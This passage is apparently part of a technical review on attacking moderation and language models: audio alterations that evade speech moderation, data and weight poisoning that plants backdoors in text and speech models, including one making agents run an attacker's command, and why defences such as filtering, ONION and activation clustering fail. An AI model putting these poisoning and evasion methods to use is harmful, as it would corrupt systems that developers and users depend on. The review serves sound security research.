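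The closest work is on abusive speech. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, WeChat, Bilibili and TikTok to see how people disguise speech from filters. From these they derived 14 kinds of alteration, such as changing the speed, boosting the bass or replacing an offensive word with one that sounds similar. They applied the alterations to synthetic speech and sent the results to five commercial moderation services. Judging by their behavior, most of the services transcribe the audio and then moderate the text.

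The services missed 16.7% to 51.1% of the altered clips on average, counting only clips that they had caught before the change. The results for abusive speech show how much depends on the alteration. (Tencent, which had the highest average, doesn't offer this category.)

| Alteration | Gladia | AssemblyAI | Baidu | Nextdata | Audio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 5.2% | 18.1% |
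| Faster or slower speech | 3.8% | 1.1% | 36.0% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Similar-sounding words or accents | 46.2% | 40.4% | 39.5% | 16.7% | 28.7% |
| More bass | 79.7% | 38.6% | 43.0% | 26.0% | 96.8% |
| Ring modulation | 84.8% | 75.0% | 44.2% | 96.9% | 58.5% |

Ring modulation multiplies the waveform by a steady tone, which makes a voice sound metallic. Listeners would notice it at once but could still understand the abuse. Three annotators checked 2,000 altered clips and rated them 4.91 out of 5 on average for still being toxic, so the classifier's changed verdicts were nearly always wrong.

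This is good evidence that simple changes to sound can defeat deployed moderation. The study reports verdicts but not transcripts, so it doesn't show where the mistake happened. Ring modulation probably prevents the recogniser from writing the right words. With a similar-sounding word, the recogniser may transcribe the voice correctly and the text filter may miss the insult, which would need a different repair. The test also didn't use the optimised noise described in the last two sections. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (2025) reports that adversarial perturbations easily evade moderation that relies on a transcript.

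### Models that take the audio directly

Because a transcript leaves out so much, an obvious alternative is to classify the audio directly. Palogiannidi, Gkinis and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end architectures for ASR-free spoken language understanding*, trained networks to identify, from the audio alone, the action, object and location a spoken command referred to. Newer speech language models take audio as input and respond in text.

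A model that classifies audio directly can use information that a transcript leaves out. *Beyond Content* (2026) labels over 30,000 clips by whether the toxicity comes from the words or the voice, and finds that cues such as emotion, intonation and speed significantly improve detection. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) compares four toxicity classifiers on clips that do and don't mention a group of people. Only the classifier that could use the audio had both fewer false alarms among its flags and fewer missed cases when a clip mentioned a group. Skipping the transcript also saves time. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the delay of a cascade with Whisper-small at about a quarter to a third of a second, long enough to disturb a live conversation.

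Access to the audio doesn't guarantee better results, though. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (2024), a cascade that transcribed the speech and then classified the text got 77% of clips right, while a model that worked directly from the audio got 71.43%. The direct model was better at locating the hateful part of a clip.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared open speech language models with cascades that paired Whisper with the same language model each speech model contains, so that differences between language models wouldn't skew the results. On sorting news by topic, one speech model, Ultravox, agreed almost perfectly with its matching cascade (0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. On judging sentiment, 66% of their shared mistakes involved a bad transcript,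 and Billa points out that losing a single "not" can reverse the answer.

Billa also found the words of the transcript in the speech models' internal representations, and showed that the models needed this information to answer. So a model may still depend on a form of transcript even if it never writes one out. This varied between designs, and Qwen2-Audio agreed with its cascade much less. None of the three open speech models was better than the main cascade at recognising emotion, where the sound of the voice should have helped.

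The cascades coped better with noise. With background chatter as loud as the speech, the main cascade lost 2.6 percentage points on sentiment, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 and went from slightly better than the cascade to clearly worse. These are older models, and newer ones may cope better. More importantly, the cascades' advantage with ordinary chatter might not survive an attack, because Whisper's tolerance of ordinary noise didn't protect it from adversarial noise in Olivier and Raj's tests.

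An attacker who has a direct model's weights can also follow the gradient from the verdict back to the sound, without text in the way, and doesn't have to change any words in a transcript. The audio model in the moderation test was apparently a public classifier from Roblox, the games company. *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment* (Liu, Nandwana and colleagues, 2024) describes a Roblox design that learns from text during training but needs only audio in use. When Wang, Wu and colleagues attacked their English audio model with ten gradient steps, it missed 90.5% of the toxic clips. However, they allowed each pressure reading to change by up to 0.1, which is loud if the readings run from −1 to 1.

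Larger audio models have a similar weakness. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) shows that adversarial noise from a nearby laptop interfered with a speech language model's transcription of a phone user's speech much more than random noise did.

Nobody seems to have used adversarial sound to repeat Billa's matched comparison, giving the attacker the same noise limit and equal knowledge of both systems. Without that comparison, the choice between a cascade and a direct model rests mostly on accuracy, speed and whether tone of voice matters. A cascade does help investigators by leaving a transcript they can compare with the recording after something goes wrong.

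## How does poisoned training data plant a chosen error in a text model?

An attacker who poisons a model's training data or weights faces two problems that evasion doesn't pose. The false data has to get past whoever collects and checks it, and the planted error has to survive any later training.

### What the attacker wants the model to learn

The crudest aim is a model that is worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text in which they had corrupted a share ε of the tokens, and compared each with a matching model trained on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity on clean test text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

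Δ(ε) ≈ *C* · εᵃ

If the training loss changes smoothly with the share of poison, theory generally predicts an exponent of 2, so doubling that share would quadruple the damage. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. This damage also makes the model do worse on ordinary tests, so its owner can notice it.

Another attacker may want the model to misclassify one particular text without changing how it classifies others, as in the 2008 attack on a competitor's expected bid. That attacker has to know roughly what the text will contain before the victim trains the model. A backdoor is more flexible because it works on any text that contains the trigger, and the attacker can choose those texts long after training.

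### How a model learns a backdoor

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, describe the usual method in three steps:

1. Pick a small share of the training examples from one class, such as negative reviews.
2. Add the trigger to each of them.
3. Change their labels to the class the attacker wants, such as "positive".

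Ordinary training then creates the backdoor. Take a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. A scathing review scores −3, which the classifier converts into a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%, that the review is positive. The attacker adds a trigger word, whose weight is still 0, and labels the review positive. The loss is now about 3.05, and training changes the weights to reduce it. Thousands of clean negative reviews keep the weights of words such as "dull" low, but no clean review contains the trigger, so its weight is free to rise. When it reaches +6, the review scores +3 and the loss falls to about 0.05.

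Testing the model on clean reviews can't reveal the backdoor. None of them contains the trigger, so the trigger's weight adds nothing to any score and accuracy stays the same. Neural networks share weights between words, so poisoning can also affect their results on clean text, but in most of the experiments below the poisoned model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy there.

### Triggers that look natural

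Early text backdoors used odd words as triggers. Later ones used features a reader would hardly notice, including sentence structure, style and punctuation, according to a survey of earlier work in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

| Trigger | How it looks to a reader | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word or string of characters | Out of place in almost any text | The word itself |
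| Fixed sentence | Ordinary in a single text | The same sentence in many training examples |
| Sentence structure | Ordinary, sometimes stiff | One structure appearing too often with one label |
| Writing style | Ordinary if the style suits the subject | One style appearing too often with one label |
| A name or phrase already in use | Ordinary | Labels that don't fit the texts |

An attacker has a reason to choose an unusual word as the trigger. A natural trigger, such as a common word, would activate the backdoor by accident, which might expose it, and clean training examples containing the word would weaken its link to the chosen error. Some attackers, however, want people to use the trigger unknowingly. If a company's name makes a model classify every review containing it as positive, customers activate the backdoor when they name the company in their reviews.

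Structure and style triggers also require the attacker to rewrite whole sentences, so preserving meaning matters again, but in a different way. The attacker now has to fool someone checking a dataset. That person never sees the original text, so the rewrite doesn't have to match it and only has to read naturally and fit its label.

The attack by Chan and colleagues, called CARA, shows how hard it is to do both. CARA's encoder turns a sentence into a vector *z*. The attacker adds a fixed direction *δ*, such as the average vector of sentences containing a chosen word, and a decoder writes a new sentence from the result:

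*z′* = (*z* + λ*δ*) / ‖*z* + λ*δ*‖

The trigger is a theme that can appear in different words, and a larger λ makes it stronger. In tests on Yelp reviews, the themes were "Asian" and "waitress", and the attacker relabelled positive reviews as negative. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on a fine-tuned BERT. An unpoisoned classifier made the same mistake on fewer than 10% of the altered reviews. The effect faded when the poisoned share fell to about 0.2% for "Asian" and 0.05% for "waitress".

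CARA also worked on sentence pairs, though the backdoor doesn't explain all of one result. At a 5% poisoning rate, BERT labeled 99.3% of altered SNLI pairs as contradictions, as the attacker wanted. An unpoisoned BERT gave 54.5% of them the same label, probably because the rewriting had often broken the link between the two sentences. When the attacker instead aimed to change contradiction to entailment, the rate rose from 0.03% without poisoning to 98.7% with it, so nearly all of that effect came from the backdoor.

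Five people judged the Yelp texts and, by majority vote, found 96% of the originals natural, but only 61% of the "waitress" texts and 29% of the "Asian" ones. They also judged 98% to 100% of the altered texts to be positive, while the poisoned dataset labels them negative, so anyone who compared the texts with their labels would find almost every poisoned example mislabelled. A hurried checker might still attribute the wrong labels to ordinary error, since readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study mislabelled 11% of unaltered reviews.

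### Correct labels and hidden triggers

A *clean-label* attack avoids this mismatch by giving every poisoned text the label a careful reader would choose. For example, the attacker might add the trigger only to reviews that really are positive. This makes the attack harder, because the model can already classify those reviews from their other words.

In the simple classifier above, the push on the trigger's weight is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the example's label. That value is about 0.95 for the mislabelled review but about 0.05, twenty times smaller, for a correctly labelled review that already scores +3. An attacker who uses correctly labelled texts therefore needs more of them, or texts whose other words leave the model unsure.

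*Concealed* poisoning hides something else. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), the poisoned training texts never contain the trigger, so a victim who notices strange results for some phrase can't find the cause by searching the data for it. The attacker looks for the poisoned set *P* that does most to produce the wanted error after training:

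minimise over *P*: attack loss of the model trained on (clean data + *P*)

Retraining the model for every candidate word would take far too long, so Wallace and colleagues simulate a single training step, where η is the learning rate:

θ′ = θ − η · ∇ℓ(clean data + *P*; θ)

The attacker then calculates how each token in *P* affects the attack loss at the new weights θ′, and swaps tokens much as HotFlip does. The search starts with negative sentences that contain the trigger and are labelled "positive", and continues until every trigger token has been replaced. The attacker doesn't have the victim's weights, so they average the gradients over several models they have trained themselves.

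The main test used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fine-tuned on 67,439 examples from film reviews. The trigger was the title of a James Bond film. Fifty poisoned examples, none of which contained the title, made up 0.07% of the data and caused the model to classify 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. When the poisoned examples contained the title, the attack succeeded every time. Accuracy on other text fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%.

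Models that generate or translate text were harder to control. With 150 poisoned examples in its training data, a dialogue model wrote negative continuations about a certain phone nearly 20% of the time. The same number of examples made a translation system translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" over 40% of the time, though these examples could contain the word "coffee".

The concealment works against a search but much less well against a human reader. Many of the poisoned texts are barely grammatical, and one labeled "positive" includes the phrase "a big fat waste of time". These examples aren't clean-label, and a person who checked them would probably reject them.

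### Poison in a downloaded model

Few developers train a language model from scratch. Most download one and fine-tune it, so an attacker can publish a model with a backdoor already in its weights. Fine-tuning might then overwrite the backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, looked for weights that would resist this. In one step of fine-tuning, the backdoor's loss changes by about

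−η · (∇ℓ_backdoor · ∇ℓ_fine-tuning)

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor's loss rises and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore penalised opposing gradients while preparing the weights:

minimise ℓ_backdoor + λ · max(0, −∇ℓ_backdoor · ∇ℓ_fine-tuning)

They also replaced each trigger word's embedding with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews. The triggers were words that rarely appear in fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning barely changes their embeddings.

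The attacker can calculate the fine-tuning gradient from the victim's own dataset or from a different dataset for a similar task. The table shows how often the trigger made a fine-tuned BERT give the attacker's label:

| Task | Unpoisoned model | Poison made with the victim's dataset | Poison made with another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews called positive | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
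| Offensive posts called harmless | 7.3% | 100% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Spam called legitimate | 0.4% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

Spam was harder to attack, even though the attacker inserted 30 trigger words per email, probably because a spam email contains so many obvious signs of spam. The 60.5% also overstates the attack's usefulness, because that model's F1 score on clean email fell from 99.0 to 68.8, which its owner would notice. The attack on film reviews still worked every time when the triggers were company names.

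The victim's training settings also affect the attack's success. When Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the success rate on film reviews fell to between 50% and 63.1%, but those settings also reduced an unpoisoned model's accuracy by two percentage points. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) makes the backdoor more durable by planting it in the model's first layers, because fine-tuning tends to remove backdoors from the higher layers.

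### The 250-document study

Large language models learn much of what they know from the public web, where anyone can publish. In earlier work, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a percentage of the training text, often 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

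Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. This effect is harmless in itself, and researchers can measure it without further training. They compared the perplexity of the model's writing with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a clear success.

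The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the backdoor appeared after the models had trained on similar numbers of them.

The study leaves out several things that matter for real attacks. It tested no model above 13 billion parameters and didn't put the poisoned models through realistic later training. It also didn't show that 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour, such as inserting flaws into computer code. Anthropic points out in its account that an attacker's main obstacle is getting documents into the training data, since anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

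Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In a formula fitted to the results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely grows, though slightly different data could produce a different formula. In the smallest dataset, the required number rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate by a factor of 16.

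These results add to earlier work on *instruction tuning*, which trains a language model to follow requests using examples of many tasks. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on Google's T5 in which about 100 poisoned examples gave chosen words and phrases a negative meaning. Another attack scattered several triggers across the instruction and its accompanying text. The earlier studies often reported the poisoned share and didn't vary the amount of clean data, so their results couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples mattered.

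### A fixed number or a fixed share?

In the simple classifier, adding clean reviews doesn't lower the trigger's weight, because they don't contain the trigger. This suggests why the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share for a backdoor. General quality depends on all the weights, which clean and corrupted text pull in different directions. The damage that Halder and colleagues measured can therefore grow with the poisoned share without contradicting the 250-document study.

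But 250 isn't a general threshold. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more harmful behaviour. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each and then, using only clean data, taught them to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the finished model run a command of the attacker's choosing. When poison made up 0.1% of the original training text, the attack succeeded on these shares of requests:

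| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path in the user's request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string in other text the model reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

A request counts as a success if the model runs the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure is generous, because a request with only an 8% chance of working on each attempt would have about a 93% chance of counting as a success.

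The researchers then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare string and a single training run at each level. Success fell from 20.0% at the full amount to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The 2025 study got a far stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, so the number needed seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the training that follows. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text fell together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

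It showed that poison doesn't need to contain examples of the behaviour. Documents that stated the rule as a fact, in ordinary prose, worked much better than sample conversations. For the file path and the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% with these documents and 3.2% with sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of replies but doesn't correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

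### Does later training remove the poison?

In that experiment, the backdoor seldom worked straight after the original training, because the models hadn't yet learned the conversation format used for requests. The first of three clean training stages taught them that format, and the backdoor emerged. The other two stages hardly weakened it. In the largest model, the success rate for the file path was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Larger models had higher success rates.

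Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend. Their poisoned data made models favour one company over a rival without a trigger. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the original effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

The different kinds of poison may explain this. Clean conversations never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the rule, whereas many kinds of text can shift a general preference for a company. The training also differed, because Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more. Testing both kinds of poison with the same training would show which difference matters.

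Further training works much better when it opposes the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the rate fell to almost zero. A defender can only do this after guessing what the backdoor does.

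### Defences and how they fail

Filtering the training data seems an obvious first defense against poisoning. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would reach a language model's training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those pages survived filtering. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, if the sites accepted the comments and left them up.

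The filters removed most pages, but mainly for reasons unrelated to the poison, since only slightly more pages (7.2%) survived with their original comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. This rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

For smaller datasets, people can inspect the most suspicious examples. Wallace and colleagues ranked training texts by perplexity to look for the 50 poisoned examples they had planted. A checker who read the top 622 texts, about 9% of the total, would have found only 18 of them, because film critics also write unusual sentences. Ranking texts by how close their embeddings were to the misclassified sentences worked better, but finding 42 of the 50 still meant reading 1,555 texts, and the defender must already know the trigger to use this method. CARA's "waitress" reviews would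 pass a perplexity filter because their perplexity was lower than that of genuine reviews (20.3 against 25.9).

*ONION*, a defence from 2021, checks each input before the classifier reads it. It removes words that make a text much less predictable:

suspicion of word *w* = perplexity(text) − perplexity(text without *w*)

ONION scores a string by how much it raises a sentence's perplexity, so a stray string that raises it from 40 to 300 gets a suspicion score of 260, and ONION deletes it. This kind of filter also flags harmless words, because real text is full of unusual names, slang and typos. It misses triggers that consist of a sentence structure or style, because no single word is out of place.

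A defender can also try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. Kurita and colleagues tested every word in the vocabulary to see how often adding it changed the classifier's answer. Rare words that changed the answer very often stood out clearly in the poisoned models for film reviews and offensive posts, but less so in the spam model, where the backdoor was weaker. Testing one word at a time would also miss a trigger made of several words. More advanced tools search for likely triggers with gradients or a text generator, but they can only find the kinds of trigger they are designed to look for. They may also raise false alarms, because the universal triggers described earlier change the answers of unpoisoned models.

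A defender can retrain a model on clean data without knowing the trigger. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues found that 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero. But Kurita and colleagues designed their poisoned weights to survive fine-tuning, and the backdoor in the command-running models still worked after three stages of clean training. A defender can also stop training early, since a model usually learns its main task before it fully learns the poison. This reduces accuracy somewhat, and a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't tell when to stop.

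Hu and colleagues recommend checking what a model does as well as what it reads, for example by asking a person to approve risky commands before they run. This works whatever the trigger is. It helps less with a spam filter, which only labels emails, because someone would have to read an email to know that a "not spam" label was wrong.

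## Does a backdoor planted in speech data survive the step from sound to text?

A trigger for a speech model can be almost any feature of the sound, such as a click, rain in the background, an inaudible tone or the quality of a voice. The attacker adds it to some training recordings and pairs them with a false label or transcript. The model then learns the backdoor much as a text classifier does.

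In a cascade, where a speech recogniser passes its transcript to a second model, an audio backdoor has to be planted in the recogniser. A clean recogniser leaves a trigger such as a click out of the transcript, so the second model can't learn to respond to it unless the click happens to cause a distinctive transcription error. A poisoned recogniser can turn the same click into words that reach the second model.

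Most studies test attacks on classifiers that sort one-second clips into about ten spoken commands, rather than on systems that transcribe speech. Attacking a classifier only requires changing one label, which is easier than changing one or all of the words in a transcript.

### Sounds and voices as triggers

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pmeta-TLA*, distinguish triggers that add a sound from triggers that alter the speech itself, such as its pitch, rhythm or timbre (the quality that makes one voice differ from another). They compared six on classifiers of ten commands, using a collection of about 65,000 clips. These are the results for one classifier, with the number of poisoned clips each attack needed to reach its best success rate:

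| Trigger | Attack success rate | Poisoned clips |
|---|---|---|
| Short burst of noise | 95.3% | 550 |
| Music or other everyday sounds | 94.3% | 450 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 95.4% | 400 |
| Raised pitch with a short hidden sound | 97.1% | 350 |
| Whole clip converted to another voice | 99.1% | 300 |
| Part of the clip converted to another voice | 98.9% | 350 |

The researchers devised the last trigger themselves. It was no more effective than converting the whole clip, but they designed it to be harder for voice-checking software to detect.

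Ultrasonic tones are less dependable than the table suggests. A recording with 16,000 readings per second can't hold frequencies above 8,000 hertz, which is within human hearing, so it can't hold an ultrasonic tone. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) tried a 21,000-hertz tone on clips from the same collection. It worked on 14.6% of them with one classifier and 2.5% with another. The outcome probably depends on how researchers process the audio.

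Xin and colleagues focused on natural sounds as triggers. With 5% of the training clips poisoned, rain, a whistle and a bird call each set off the backdoor in 96% to nearly 100% of clips, and accuracy on clean clips fell by at most about two percentage points. Rain still worked more than 90% of the time when they poisoned 2% of the clips, or when the sound lasted only a tenth of a second. Rain can also set off the backdoor with no attacker present. That makes the attack easier to carry out, but the owner may notice that the system fails whenever it rains.

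Attackers can also make triggers with speech synthesis. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, added a snippet of synthetic speech to recordings and labelled them "angry". The attack success rate, averaged over four models, ranged from 53.1% on a Mandarin dataset to 96.3% on an Arabic one. These figures come from training sets in which 60% of the recordings were poisoned, although the paper describes its poisoning ratios as low. Few attackers control that much data. The success rate also counts recordings that really were angry, which could considerably inflate the Arabic result because that dataset has only three emotions.

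### Taking the trigger out again

Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, a paper first presented in 2024, tried to clean triggered commands as they arrive. Their defence has two stages:

1. Mix copies of the clip with other sounds and classify each copy. The label of a clean command tends to change, while a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's label.
2. If the label hardly changes, use a small network to find the parts of the sound that belong to the trigger, silence them, and classify the clip again.

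The first stage uses average entropy to measure how much the answers vary. If the classifier labels a copy "stop" with 99% confidence and gives the remaining 1% to one other command, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If it gives ten commands equal probability, the entropy is 3.32 bits.

The second stage cut attack success rates from 98–100% to below 10%. The classifier then labeled 61% to 95% of the cleaned clips correctly. It did worst when the trigger was random noise, which covers the same frequencies as speech, so silencing the noise also damages the speech. When clips without a trigger were sent to this stage by mistake, accuracy on them fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

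To train the small network, the defender needs clean recordings to compare with the triggered ones, usually of the same spoken word, but someone who has just caught an attack may not know what that word was. Xin and Lv also assumed that attackers prefer frequencies away from the speech, and didn't test a trigger built to defeat the defence. If the trigger is a converted voice, the defence has no separate sound to silence.

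### Planting an error in a transcript

*VenoMave* (Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020), the early attack on transcription, uses no trigger. It poisons the training data so that the finished recogniser mistranscribes one recording chosen in advance, for example writing "nine" for a recording of someone saying "eight".

The recogniser handled only spoken digits. Its network assigned each frame of sound to a small piece of a word, so the attack had to change the assignment of several frames. For each one, Aghakhani and colleagues altered frames in training recordings of "nine" until their internal representations surrounded that of the target:

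minimise ‖Φ(target frame) − average of Φ(poisoned frames)‖²

Here Φ is the network without its last layer. That layer is linear, so if it assigns all the poisoned frames to the same piece of "nine", it must do the same for any point between them. The attacker doesn't have the victim's network, so they make the poison work on several networks of their own.

Altering 25 seconds of a training set of over four hours, or 0.17%, was enough for the attack to succeed on 26 of 30 chosen recordings (86.67%). In simulated rooms, it succeeded up to 73.33% of the time. The poisoned recordings kept their correct transcripts, and listeners correctly transcribed more than 85% of them. Listeners might still have noticed something odd, because the noise in the altered frames was almost as loud as the speech. Limiting the noise based on hearing thresholds cut the success rate to 43.33%, even though the limit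 allowed noise up to 30 dB above those thresholds.

Later attacks on full transcription used triggers and usually gave every poisoned recording the same false transcript, which makes them easy to detect. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) removed transcripts that appeared too often in the training data, which cut the average success rate of two such attacks from 97.4% to zero.

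Their own attack lays a fixed noise of about 0.4 seconds over one randomly chosen word per recording and replaces that word in the transcript. A recogniser trained on these recordings could then write "accepted" when the noise was played over "denied". With 10% of the recordings poisoned, the attack worked 89.3% of the time on average across four recognisers and two languages. With 1% poisoned, it worked 37% to 66% of the time on the two recognisers tested. The words around the target were barely affected, so the false transcript still reads naturally. As the scam-call example showed, changing one word can be enough to change a classifier's output.

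Filtering out repeated transcripts did nothing against this attack. Nafez and colleagues also adapted the detection idea behind SpeechGuard to single words, but in a test on 30 poisoned recordings, the entropy was almost the same for triggered words (0.92) as for others (0.99). Four stronger defences, which retrain or prune the model, reduced the attack's average success rate to 29.1% but raised the word error rate on clean speech from 21.5% to 45.0%. On Whisper-small, heavy MP3 compression cut the success rate from 90.8% to 61.1% without harming clean transcripts, though an attacker could design a noise that survives compression.

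### Which part of the model carries the backdoor?

Many newer speech systems combine components trained by different organisations. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) examines the components of such a system to find where a backdoor is located. In this system, an audio encoder turns the sound into vectors, a connector converts them into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the transcript or describes the speaker.

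Fortier and colleagues added a 0.22-second typewriter click, as loud as the speech, to 5% of the training recordings and replaced their transcripts with a fixed sentence. After training on this data, the whole system transcribed 99.2% of recordings containing the click as exactly that sentence. Its word error rate on clean speech was 2.1%, slightly better than the unpoisoned system's 2.5%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. With three other encoders, including Whisper's, the attack success rate was 91% to 94%.

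A single click didn't work for transcription because it affects only the sound near it, while the planted sentence has to replace words throughout the recording. The click had to repeat every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. A second backdoor, which made the system label any speaker "angry", needed only one click, and repeating it lowered the success rate by about 10%.

The researchers then poisoned some parts and kept others clean. In the first seven rows of this table, any part not trained on poisoned data came from a clean system and stayed frozen. In the last three rows, one part came from the fully poisoned system and stayed frozen while the other two were trained on clean data.

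| Poisoned part | Planted sentence | "Angry" |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Connector and language model | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Encoder and language model | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Encoder and connector | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder, reused with clean retraining | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector, reused with clean retraining | 0% | 19.1% |
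| Language model, reused with clean retraining | 0% | 17.2% |

Keeping one part of the system clean does not reliably protect it, and poisoning the encoder alone works nearly as well as poisoning everything. When only the language model was poisoned, the planted-sentence backdoor worked 0% of the time, probably because a clean encoder produces almost the same vectors with and without the click. Some trace of the click must still get through, since the emotion backdoor worked 57.1% of the time. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the language model, so the 0% result may not hold for a model trained in full.

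For developers who reuse pretrained parts, the last three rows matter most. Training the rest of the system on clean data removed the transcription backdoor completely, whichever part was poisoned. It didn't remove the emotion backdoor from a reused encoder. (The 19.1% and 17.2% are close to what chance would give with six emotions.)

To find out why, Fortier and colleagues compared the vectors of 100 recordings with and without the trigger. For transcription, the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.62 after the poisoned encoder and almost 1 after the cleanly trained connector, which had learned to discard the effect of the click. For emotion, the similarity after the connector was only 0.93. They suggest that clean training corrects a false transcript because it plainly contradicts the speech, while "angry" is a plausible label for many voices. The amount of clean data may also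 matter, since the emotion dataset consists of 91 actors repeating 12 sentences and the transcription data came from a much larger set of audiobooks.

So clean retraining helps, but a developer can't assume that it has worked for every task. This attack was also simple in that it didn't prepare the encoder to survive retraining, whereas Kurita and colleagues did prepare the weights of text models this way.

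A developer might instead try to find the poisoned recordings before training on them. A common method, activation clustering, sorts the internal vectors of all the examples with one label into two groups, assuming the poisoned ones will form their own group. Here the two groups mostly split by the speaker's gender. The encoder's vectors hold information about the words, the voice and the mood as well as the trigger, and the trigger wasn't the largest difference between them.

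Dividing the data into four groups isolated the poison, but Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error. A defender wouldn't know how many groups to use or which one to delete. In the emotion data, for instance, one unpoisoned group consisted mostly of people saying the same sentence. This hardly matters for the transcription backdoor, because every poisoned recording has the same transcript and counting identical transcripts would expose them.

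### When a written transcript comes in between

The parts of this system exchange vectors, which can carry traces of a click or a mood that a written transcript leaves out. The emotion results therefore have no direct equivalent in a true cascade, but the planted sentence does because it is already text.

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, tested a true cascade. Their attacker fine-tunes a recogniser and passes it on to the victim. The trigger is one person's natural voice, so nobody has to play a sound. The attacker first trains the recogniser to tell speakers apart as well as transcribe them:

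loss = transcription loss + 0.3 · speaker-identification loss

A second round of training teaches the model to add an instruction to the target's transcripts and leave other people's unchanged. Two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech were enough.

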